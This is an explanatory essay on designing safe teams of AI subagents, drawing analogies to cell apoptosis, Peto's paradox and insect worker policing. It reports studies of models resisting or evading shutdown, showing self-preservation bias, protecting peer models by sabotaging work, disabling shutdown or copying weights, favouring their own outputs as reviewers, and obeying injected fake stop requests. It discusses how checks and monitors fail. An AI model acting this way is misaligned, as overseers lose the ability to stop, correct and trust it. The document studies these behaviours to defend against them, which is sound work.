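A rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5, because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

Both extreme results are uncertain, partly because the researchers trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so it may have become partly more confused rather than more malicious. Qwen may have escaped the effect because the training method changed only part of most of its layers. Even so, the study shows that a short test can easily miss the problem. Across the eight models, training on insecure code led to no misaligned answers on eight questions from the original experiment, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the researchers' scale.

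A developer can't count on a gentler training schedule to prevent this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several, and none improved overall alignment without teaching the narrow task less well. Checking that the model still refuses harmful requests isn't enough either, because *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a misaligned model can still refuse them. The same paper cites work connecting unlearning with emergent misalignment, so removing an ability calls for the same broad tests as adding one.

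For narrow subagents, bad training examples seem more dangerous than narrowness itself. A company might train a small model on years of its own code, including flaws that nobody fixed. The company should remove as many flaws as it can, mix in ordinary examples, and test the model on subjects far from programming.

### Choosing how narrow to go

The four ways can be combined, and an operator rarely needs all of them. The table gives a starting point.

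| Way of narrowing | When to choose it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the prompt | Jobs change often and mistakes are cheap | The subagent can do anything its tools allow |
| Restricted tools and data | A wrong action would be costly | The subagent can misuse the tools it still has |
| Small model trained for one job | The same job recurs thousands of times in a fixed format | It may fail on unusual cases, and bad examples may change its behaviour elsewhere |
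| Abilities removed from the weights | One ability would be dangerous and the job never needs it | The ability may return, and useful ones may suffer |

Most teams should probably start with a clear procedure and restricted tools, since an operator can change both in minutes. Training is worthwhile only if the job stays the same for long enough.

The operator also has to decide where one role ends and the next begins. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing a task where only a single link connects two parts. In the web shop, finding out where the passwords are stored is a good job for a subagent, because it only has to return one short answer. Changing the login page and the code behind it is a poor job to split, because each change affects the other.

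Their results mostly fit this rule. A single agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7% of command-line tasks, while three existing methods of splitting the work solved between 67% and 71%. On everyday assignments, which were easier to divide, the researchers' own method scored 71.8 and the single agent scored 53.6.

A role may be too narrow if every subagent does its own part correctly but the combined answer is wrong. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), models that already investigated thoroughly on their own lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy when the work was split, and regained only 6.4. They lost accuracy only on tasks that linked a database with documents and web searches, not on tasks that stayed within files or a single database.

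The team's messages can also contain signs that roles may be too narrow. A subagent may keep asking for the same background, or its instructions may be longer than the work it returns. It may also be unable to say who will use its result and how the result could hurt them. To test this, the operator can merge two neighbouring roles and rerun the task with the same total budget. If the merged subagent does at least as well and notices more problems, the roles were too narrow.

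## Building subagents that shut themselves down

A narrow role limits what a faulty subagent can damage, but the subagent may keep doing damage until somebody notices. The body has faster protection, because damaged cells usually destroy themselves, and many healthy ones die too if they stop receiving signals from their neighbours. Operators can make subagents stop in similar ways, although a subagent, unlike a cell, may have a reason to resist.

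### How a cell destroys itself

Apoptosis often starts inside the cell. According to *The occurrence of cancer in vertebrates*, p53, the protein encoded by the TP53 gene, triggers it when damage or other stress passes a threshold. The protein causes holes to open in the outer membrane of the mitochondria, and other proteins leak out and activate caspases, enzymes that cut up proteins. Nearly every cell already contains inactive caspases, so it can die within hours.

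A signal from outside can activate the same enzymes. Killer T cells, a type of immune cell, trigger apoptosis in virus-infected cells. According to Biology Pages, an online textbook, killer T cells also kill one another as an immune response winds down, because leftover T cells might attack the body. Some viruses have countermeasures that keep infected cells alive.

Cells can also die because a signal stops. Most animal cells need a steady supply of survival signals, and Scientific American's *The Bacteria that Commit Honourable Suicide* describes death as the cells' default state. In parts of the developing nervous system, about half the neurons die, many because they get too little of a survival signal from the tissue they connect to. Many cells that drift out of their proper place die for a similar reason.

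The cell then breaks down in a fixed order, as the British Society for Cell Biology describes in *Inducing Apoptosis*. Its DNA packs together and the cell shrinks, the nucleus breaks up, and the remains split into small sealed parcels that immune cells engulf. A cell that dies from a burn spills its contents instead, which causes inflammation. Orderly death takes energy, as LibreTexts' *Active (altruistic) cell death* points out, so it has to begin while the cell still has some.

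### Why large animals don't get far more cancer

If every cell had the same chance of turning cancerous, large animals would get far more cancer than small ones. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) note in *Paradoxical indeed* that people have 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live 30 times as long, yet don't get orders of magnitude more cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

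Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a simple model in which cancer risk is proportional to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a rock hyrax, its small relative, and its longer lifespan multiplies the risk by about another 1,000. It should then have over a million times the hyrax's risk. (Lynch's total is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) In fact, about 4.5% of each species get cancer.

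The same arithmetic applies to agent teams. If each subagent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure, a team of 10 has a 0.1% chance of at least one such failure, but a team of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Safeguards that are good enough for a small team may therefore be inadequate for a large one.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) dispute the paradox in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. They compared 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Compton and colleagues reply that the increase is modest, whereas Peto's argument predicts an enormous one. The two sides partly agree, since Butler and colleagues also conclude that birds and mammals evolved better defences against cancer as they evolved larger bodies. They estimate that an Asian elephant has the cancer rate expected of an animal a tenth of its size.

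It is less clear how much of this protection comes from apoptosis. Humans have one TP53 gene, with a copy from each parent, and people with one defective copy have a lifetime cancer risk of about 90%, according to *Peto's Paradox*. Elephants have 20 TP53 genes. *TP53 copy number expansion* (Sulak et al., 2016) found that elephant cells are extremely sensitive to DNA damage and that the extra genes contribute to this.

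Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53*, doubts that natural selection favoured all those extra genes. Fourteen of the 19 encode at most 88 of the protein's 390 building blocks, and their number fits a model in which they accumulated by chance. One or a few may still help. Nunney estimates an animal's risk of a given cancer as

*C* × (*u* × *k* × *T*)^*M*,

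where *C* is the number of stem cells, *u* the mutation rate per division, *k* the number of divisions a year, *T* the number of years and *M* the number of mutations a cell needs to become cancerous. With Nunney's figures for colorectal cancer, the part in brackets is about 0.02 for an elephant, so each additional mutation needed cuts the risk about 50-fold. An elephant would need only about two more tumour-suppressing genes than its hyrax-sized ancestor. But the formula treats the mutations as independent. If one mutation could disable several safeguards, the extra ones would help much less.

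Large animals also have other defences. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* suggests that elephant cells are good at pausing to repair their DNA as well as at self-destructing. Bowhead whales seem to rely heavily on repair, as Paniagua and Joyce (2026) explain in *Insights into a long life without cancer*. Too much self-destruction is harmful. *The p53 Super-Hub Architecture* describes mice whose p53 is always active, which resist cancer but age early. Other mice have extra TP53 genes with normal controls, so their p53 stays low until damage occurs, and they don't age early.

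### Expiry, self-checks and a clean ending

In *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct*, Sterritt and Hinchey suggested giving software agents something like apoptosis, long before language models could act as agents. *Apoptotic Computing* dates the project to 2002 and describes its aim as "Programmed Death by Default". The researchers applied the idea to software agents and to swarms of spacecraft, where it could stop a probe that nobody can reach by radio.

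Under death by default, a subagent may run for a limited time, say ten minutes, and the software then stops it unless the orchestrator has renewed its permission. The subagent therefore stops even if the orchestrator crashes or loses track of it, whereas a stop command works only if somebody notices a problem and the command arrives.

Shorter permission periods limit the damage a lost subagent can do but create more chances for a renewal to fail accidentally. An eight-hour task needs 47 renewals at ten-minute intervals. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, about 4.6% of healthy runs will end early. With one-hour periods, only 0.7% will, but a lost subagent may run for up to an hour. The orchestrator should also check for progress before renewing, and the subagent must not be able to renew its own permission. Tumour cells escape the body's control in a similar way, by making their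 own growth signals.

A self-check is the counterpart of p53. The software around a subagent can check for signs of trouble, such as a command that has failed ten times in a row or an attempt to write outside the assigned folder. Like p53, it can pause the run for repair first and end it only if the trouble continues. An ordinary program should do the checking where possible, because a planted instruction that corrupts the model's work may also corrupt the model's check of that work.

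The operator also needs a way to end a run from outside, without the model's consent. A program rather than a model should carry out the shutdown, because models have sometimes protected other models from being shut down. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a controller that keeps a record, which the agents can't change, of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules. When the controller stops an agent, it uses the record to cancel that work and revoke the agent's access. If the record is incomplete, the controller may miss some of the work or interrupt unrelated tasks. It also can't stop anything that has moved outside its control, which is a good reason to use passwords and access keys that expire automatically.

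Ending a run abruptly can do damage. Suppose a subagent is converting the web shop's stored passwords to a new format when its time runs out. If the software just ends the process, half the customers may be unable to log in, and the subagent's database key may still work. The software should reserve some of the time and budget for the subagent to finish or undo the current change and write a short status note. Then the software itself should revoke the key. If a self-check ended the run, no other subagent should read the note until someone has reviewed it, because it may pass the fault on.

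### A thousand subagents, ten of them faulty

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 subagents and 10 are faulty. A self-check that catches 90% of faulty subagents leaves 1 running. A second check that is equally good and fails independently leaves an average of 0.1, or one faulty subagent in every ten batches. But if the fault that gets past the first check also disables the second, 1 remains.

The checks also end some healthy runs. If each check has a 2% false-alarm rate, the first ends about 20 of the 990 healthy runs. It therefore stops about 29 runs, of which only 9 are faulty.

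| Arrangement | Faulty runs that continue | Healthy runs that end |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 20 |
| Two independent checks, either of which can end a run | 0.1 | 39 |
| Two independent checks that must agree | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Second check disabled by the same fault, either can end a run | 1 | 39 |

In the last case, the second check loses the operator some work and brings no benefit. With partial overlap, where a fifth of the faults that escape the first check also disable the second, 0.28 faulty runs remain on average, nearly three times as many as with independent checks. Adding more checks with the same weakness can never bring the average below 0.2. Cancer often involves this kind of failure, since most tumours have a damaged or inactive TP53.

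Two checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. For example, one could count failed commands while the other, on a separate machine, compares the changed files with the assignment. If both checks instead prompt the same model to say whether its work looks safe, they are much more likely to fail together, because copies of a model tend to miss the same problems.

The 2% has to be the false-alarm rate for a whole run. If a check follows each of 100 steps and has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, it will end 87% of healthy runs. False alarms do less damage if they pause a run for review instead of ending it, but this takes a reviewer's time.

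### Do models stop when told to?

An orderly handover depends on the model's cooperation, even though expiry doesn't. A subagent with broad access might also interfere with the software that stops it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested how seven models respond to a request to stop. It inserted the request into records of agents working on programming tasks and examined what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator.

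Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results. Its last column comes from a separate test, without signatures, in which the researchers hid a fake request in a file or query result that the agent read.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
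|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who sent the request. Without signatures, a model that stops readily is also easy for an attacker to stop. But signatures don't solve everything, since 61% of the failures to comply in the developers' sessions came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine.

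Models often gave the unfinished task as their reason for not stopping. When one stop order mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi K3 replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In about 19% of the explained failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but mistakenly chose the command for postponing. Without signatures, 77% of the failures involved no stated refusal or delay, and most of those agents kept working. An operator should therefore watch what agents do after a stop request as well as what they write.

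Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and gave them no chance to prevent a request from being sent, so a model that would manipulate its operator into never making one would still get a perfect score.

### Task focus or self-preservation

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an earlier test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers also told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

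Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. With the original instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 7% of 1,000 runs. A warning that it must allow shutdown raised this to 84%, and clear instructions that shutdown came first, and how to comply, raised it to 100%. Compliance stayed at 100% when they told the model that a newer one would replace it. (The 7% overstates the resistance, because they counted any other action as a failure, even looking at a file before complying.)

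They concluded that the model was trying to finish its task and didn't know which instruction took priority. In its reasoning, the model sometimes treated the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle. When it was told to shut down only after finishing the task, it always complied.

A critic in the online discussion replied that this is the worry, because an agent with no survival instinct can still resist shutdown if it has a task and can work out what would interrupt it. A defender of the study answered that a goal from the instructions is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task, because the operator can add a rule that overrides the instructed goal.

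Clear instructions to a subagent seem to work very well in the situations researchers have tested. But an operator can't write a rule for every way that a subagent might protect its task. The tests also don't cover a model that acquired a harmful goal in training, which an instruction might not override.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) reports a bias that is harder to explain as task focus. The researchers asked 23 models to compare the same two AI systems twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of its slightly better replacement. They counted a bias when a model wanted to keep the current system while playing that role but replace it while playing the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% for 13 models.

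The models may partly have been arguing for the role they were given. An instruction to accept replacement cut the rate from 77% to 32% in one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33% to 3% in a version that reasons at length. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because Sonnet 4.5 also accepted replacement by weaker models. Whatever the cause, a subagent shouldn't decide whether to renew its own run.

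### Why a cell has nothing to lose

A gut cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so selection favoured cells that die when their survival endangers the body. Cells, even cancerous ones, don't predict what will happen after they die.

An agent's task, by contrast, can give it a stake in continuing. Suppose it cares only about finishing the task and obeying its operator. Let *p* be the chance that the task gets done if the agent continues, *q* the chance if it stops, and *w* the weight it gives to a stop request. It has a reason to resist if

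*p* − *q* > *w*.

If the agent would finish 95% of the time and nobody else would take over, the difference is 0.95. If a successor could pick up its saved work and finish 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.05, so even a weak tendency to obey would be enough to make it stop. A clean handover may therefore make agents more likely to stop. The experiments offer some support for this. Gemini often tried to save or submit its answers before shutting down, and Migliarini and colleagues found less bias when they described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system. But a handover won't help if the agent has an aim that its successor doesn't share, and that is when the operator most needs it to stop.

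A stop request can also change what the agent believes. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes should take an urgent request to stop as evidence that continuing would do harm, which lowers the value of continuing if the agent believes the request is genuine. Thorstad also thinks that current tests provide little evidence about whether an agent would resist shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe, because none of the models in the maths test could do serious harm.

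In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose eliminating an agent's stake in continuing to run by giving it the goal of being shut down. The main objection is that such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening to misbehave, though Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem manageable.

Cullen and colleagues instead train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one simple game, an agent can press a button to get three extra moves and collect another coin. An ordinary agent presses it, but an agent that is neutral about run length does so only half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. A subagent should lose less usefulness if the orchestrator sets its running time. But a neutral subagent might not ask for more time when its task needs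 it, so the orchestrator would have to judge from the subagent's progress whether to give it more.

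## Having agents police one another

A subagent that doesn't stop itself when something goes wrong will carry on until something else detects the problem. An orchestrator can't follow thousands of subagents closely, so operators often have agents check one another's work. In biology, policing means that members of a group detect and suppress one another's selfish acts. The best-known cases are in ants, bees and wasps, whose colonies cooperate closely even though their members differ genetically and could each gain by being selfish. A colony may therefore be a better model than a body for teams whose agents come from several vendors or work for several clients.

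### Why worker bees eat one another's eggs

Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs. In insect colonies, ordinary workers and sometimes the queen do the policing. Insects have no special police caste, as Milius reports in Science News.

The usual explanation starts from an oddity of bee genetics. Females have two sets of genes, one from each parent, but males have only one set, from their mother. A male therefore passes identical genes to all his daughters. Two workers with the same father have a relatedness of 0.75, of which 0.5 comes through the father and 0.25 through the queen. Workers with different fathers have only the 0.25. If *n* males father equal numbers of workers, two workers share a father with probability 1/*n*, so their average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5/*n*, a formula that *Polyandry may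 mitigate the negative impact of reproductive interference among bumblebees* applies to real colonies. A worker's son carries half her genes, so his average relatedness to the other workers is half as large:

0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

The queen's sons have a relatedness of 0.25 to every worker, however often she mates.

| Number of males the queen mates with | Worker's relatedness to other workers' sons | Worker's relatedness to the queen's sons |
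|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

By Hamilton's rule, selection favors workers policing each other's egg-laying once their queen has mated with more than two males, if policing doesn't harm the colony. A worker's relatedness to her own sons is 0.5, so she would gain most by laying eggs herself and eating everyone else's. Workers therefore don't have to be unselfish to police each other.

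Agents with different clients can be in a similar position. Suppose three firms each send an agent to a joint project and split the profit equally. If one agent pads its firm's bill by $900, the other two firms lose $300 each. Either firm has a reason to check the bill if checking costs less than $300, even if its own agent would pad a bill given the chance, though each would prefer the other to do the checking. Copies that all work for one operator have no such stake, so they will check one another only if instructions or training lead them to.

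The conflict disappears if workers can't reproduce. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) shows that selection then acts entirely between colonies, so a colony can evolve as if it were one organism maximising its own reproduction. This holds whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves. Similarly, an operator who removes any private gain from cheating needs less policing among agents, though reviewers may still help catch honest mistakes.

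### What policing achieves

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. Laying workers don't do other work, so the colony produces less as more of them lay. In a large colony, the balance comes when the share of laying workers is

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the average relatedness among workers. That gives 14% if the queen mates once and 54% if she mates ten times, as a honeybee queen typically does. In honeybee colonies without a queen, which don't police, about 40% of workers lay eggs. In colonies with a queen, at most 0.1% do.

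In 2006, the same two biologists compared nine wasp species and the honeybee. The more reliably a species' colonies killed worker-laid eggs, the fewer of their workers laid any. In colonies with a queen, workers laid more often in species where they were more closely related. But in colonies without a queen, more closely related workers laid less often, as Hamilton's rule predicts. This suggests that relatedness produces some restraint, but that extreme restraint depends on policing. Ten species is a small sample, though, and a colony that loses its queen also loses her chemical signals, which affect whether workers lay.

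Worker insects evolved restraint over many generations because the eggs they laid were often eaten and seldom produced offspring. An individual worker doesn't learn restraint from having its egg eaten. Agents won't evolve similar restraint unless something selects among them. Review can remove an agent's bad work, but it will deter the agent only if the agent knows about the review and has a reason to care, or if training included similar checks.

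Preventing selfish behaviour can also take less work than policing it. Honeybee workers decide which larvae become queens by controlling their food, and only about one female larva in 10,000 does. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so the workers can't control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of the females do, and the workers kill nearly all of these queens. An operator who lets every subagent start others and then has reviewers shut down the surplus would waste work in the same way.

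### Disputes about why policing evolved

Policing may have evolved because it makes the colony more efficient. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared 50 species and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so the relatedness argument predicts little policing. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller point out that laying workers spend less time finding food and caring for the young, and may produce more male eggs than the colony can raise.

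Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply by comparing 90 species. On average, workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in species whose workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species whose workers were more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters. But even in the second group the queen produced most of the males, which relatedness alone can't explain.

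Biologists have other explanations for policing too. Workers may kill male eggs so that the colony raises more females, or police that lay their own eggs may be removing competitors. Another proposal was that worker-laid eggs are often dead and the police are just cleaning up, but honeybees leave the queen's dead eggs alone, which counts against this idea.

In *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), Olejarz, Allen and colleagues object to how biologists have interpreted the evidence. Studies have found policing in every species examined whose queens mate several times, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. Biologists count the first result as support for the relatedness argument but explain the second by other factors, such as efficiency.

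Olejarz and colleagues also show how easily a small cost can outweigh relatedness. A new gene for policing first appears in two kinds of colony. In one, a single mate of the queen carries it, so 1/*n* of the workers police. In the other, the queen carries one copy, so half the workers do. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the share of males that are the queen's sons in these two kinds of colony, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ their output compared with a colony without police. The gene spreads if

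½(*P*₁ + *P*₂) × *E*₁ × *E*₂ > 2 − *E*₂ − (1 − *P*₁) × *E*₁.

If policing doesn't affect output, this reduces to *P*₂ > *P*₁, which is true when *n* is more than 2. Suppose the queen has ten mates and produces 98% of the males when a tenth of the workers police, and 99% when half do. The gene spreads if policing doesn't lower output, but not if output falls by 0.05% when a tenth of the workers police and by 0.25% when half do. A few police already provide nearly all the benefit, so even a tiny loss of output outweighs what more police would add. Likewise, a fourth or fifth reviewer can add too little to make up for even a small loss of output.

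### How cheats get past the police

Honeybee workers that police reproduction have to distinguish other workers' eggs from the queen's, which she marks chemically. Cheats can imitate the queen's eggs. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* describes rare honeybee lineages whose workers make queen-like chemicals, which presumably help their eggs escape detection.

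Workers of the Cape honeybee in South Africa use similar chemicals to take over colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. They lay eggs that develop into females almost identical to themselves. The host colony loses its queen and eventually dies. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, these invaders all descend from a single worker and have destroyed thousands of colonies a year since 1990. *Cancer*, a paper on the ecology of tumours, notes that biologists call selfish reproduction by workers "social cancer". The Cape bees are most like the transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils, because they outlive each colony they kill.

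Cheats can also avoid policing by acting unobserved. Queens of the red honey ant mate with two to four males, so one would expect policing, but workers mothered 12 of the 18 males in one colony. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* suggests that workers may go unnoticed because the nest has many rooms with only a few ants in each. The burden of policing may also outweigh its benefits in this species, and one colony is too little evidence to settle the question.

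An agent can likewise get its work approved by copying the signs of good work, such as a tidy summary and a list of successful tests. A reviewer should therefore run the tests itself and look in places the summary doesn't mention.

### The immune system as a specialised police force

Specialised cells do much of the body's policing. Most cells display on their surface fragments of the proteins they make, held in place by molecules called MHC class I. Killer T cells inspect these fragments and can kill a cell that displays an unfamiliar one, which may come from a virus or a mutated gene. Organ-transplant patients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system, get cancer about twice as often as other people. Viruses that cause cancer account for part of this increase, but the increase still suggests that immune surveillance normally stops some tumours.

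Some tumours escape by no longer displaying fragments, so killer T cells have nothing to recognise. Natural killer cells, another type of immune cell, partly make up for this by attacking cells that display too few MHC molecules. Other tumours carry a protein called PD-L1, which switches off T cells. Healthy tissue uses the same signal to protect itself from immune damage. Drugs that block the signal help some cancer patients but can also cause the immune system to attack healthy organs.

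Surveillance also selects for evasion. T cells kill the tumour cells they recognise, and the rest multiply. Similarly, repeated testing can favour prompts that merely pass the test.

These escapes suggest two rules for checking agents. A missing record should trigger an inspection, as missing MHC molecules do. And a subagent shouldn't be able to end its own inspection, for example by claiming that the operator has already approved the work.

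The body also tests T cells, a type of immune cell, before releasing them. They mature in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where most of them die, including many that react strongly to fragments of the body's own proteins. An operator can similarly test a new reviewer on work known to be good and reject the reviewer if it raises too many false alarms.

### Reviewers that favour their own model

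Besides having the same blind spots, a reviewer that shares weights with the agent it checks may prefer work that resembles its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier research in which models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise text they had written, and the better they were at this, the more they favoured their own text. Using a different model as the reviewer may not remove this bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave similarly.

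Much of this apparent favouritism may be confusion, however. Suppose a model gets a question wrong and then has to choose between its own answer and a better one. If it chooses its own, it may be favouring itself, or it may just not know which is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by also offering the judge an equally wrong answer from another model. They measured self-preference as

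*s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge chooses the wrong answer over the better one. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 33.5%, which looks like a strong bias. But it chose other models' wrong answers even more readily, by 7.6 percentage points. Across four earlier studies that the researchers repeated, uncertainty explained an average of about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and half the results were no longer statistically significant.

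Some of the bias was real, and it grew with model size. On a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed no preference for their own answers after the correction, but the model with 7 billion parameters favored its own by 4.9 points, the 14-billion model by 9.2 and the 32-billion model by 11.9. Without the correction, the preference had seemed to shrink as the models got larger. These models are old and small by current standards, but the trend is a good reason to test a larger model before relying on it to review its own copies.

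A reviewer that accepts bad work because it is confused needs better evidence, such as test results, or the ability to run the code. If it is instead biased toward work from its own model family, the operator needs to replace it with a model from another family. The operator can find out which problem the reviewer has by having it judge another model's work with the same faults.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that telling an LLM judge whether a text is its own can bias it in either direction. Removing authors' names from work under review is easy, but a model may still recognise its own style.

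AI judges don't always favour models from their own family. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared its judges with judges from four other model families and found no sign that the original judges had favoured Claude models. The other judges agreed with people as often as the original ones did.

### What a reviewer stands to gain

*When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a scientific field in which 50 agents submit papers and review one another's. Where the rules allow it, a reviewer can give an ally's paper the top score or mark a rival's down by two levels. Each dishonest score has a 1% chance of an audit, which leads to a suspension of two rounds. The expected penalty is therefore

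0.01 × 2 = 0.02 rounds,

so a self-interested reviewer gains from any dishonest score worth more than a fiftieth of a round to it. To deter one worth a tenth of a round, the audit rate would have to be at least 5%.

An operator creates this kind of incentive by ranking subagents against each other and then having them grade each other's work. Rewarding reviewers for each fault they report has the opposite problem, because it encourages false alarms. It is better to score a reviewer on whether its verdicts match later evidence, such as faults that an outside auditor or a customer finds.

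### Agents that protect other agents

A reviewer may also be lenient with an agent to protect it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where completing a task would lead to another model's shutdown. The prompts described their past dealings with the other model but didn't ask them to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it anyway, by introducing errors on purpose, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to comply or copying the other model's weights. They did this more often for cooperative models, at rates of up to 99%, but also for models they recognised as uncooperative.

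The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the models might be imitating how people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. The 99% is the highest rate, so we can infer little from it about the typical rate, and developers have since released newer models. In some of the shutdown tests, clear instructions about priorities removed nearly all the resistance. It would be useful to know whether they also work here.

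Using a reviewer from a different model family may also help with this. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that models show regard mostly for others in their own family. It also describes a dispute about why so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some commentators attribute it to altruism, while others think the agents reasoned that they should commit in advance to helping one another, or that training in teams had reinforced a habit of helping. The paper doesn't establish how far such regard leads to collusion.

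An operator can make a reviewer less likely to protect a subagent by leaving their past interactions out of the reviewer's context. The reviewer should only report what it finds, not decide whether to stop the subagent. To test whether the reviewer is protective, the operator can submit the same faulty work twice, once with a note that its author will be shut down if the work fails review. If the reviewer reports fewer faults with the note, it is protecting the author.

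### Habits that spread through a group

Reviewers can also become lenient together without agreeing to. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent in a group started with one of two meaningless options. Agents then took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing, yet with most models the more popular option tended to spread, often until the whole group had chosen it.

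The models all followed the same mathematical pattern as a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the majority. In the standard version of that model, an agent chooses the more popular option with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(*β* × *m*)),

where *m* is the majority's lead and *β* is the strength of the pull towards it. If the group is split 60 to 40, *m* is 0.2. With a *β* of 2, the next agent joins the majority with a probability of 69%, so the lead tends to grow. With a *β* of 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the lead tends to shrink.

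Chance can still keep a large group from agreeing. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in a group of 1,000, the largest size tested.

De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents can settle into a misaligned state through conformity alone. The experiment shows conformity but not misalignment, since neither option was better than the other. Reviewers who have evidence to examine may be harder to sway. An operator can test this by giving a reviewer obviously faulty work along with nine invented approvals and seeing whether it approves too.

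Blocking messages between agents may not keep them independent. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. When Riedl gave them different personalities and told them to think about what the others might do, they settled into complementary roles. Writer and reviewer agents that all see the team's approval rate might adjust to one another in a similar way, so it is safer not to show them the rate.

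### Peers or separate checkers

Insect colonies rely mostly on peers for policing, while bodies also have specialists. Most of the evidence on whether agent teams should use peers or specialists is indirect, but each has fairly clear strengths.

| | Peers that also do other work | Separate checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | Usually good, because they do similar work | They need time to learn the background |
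| Independence | Weak if they share weights, context or a score with the author | Stronger if all three differ |
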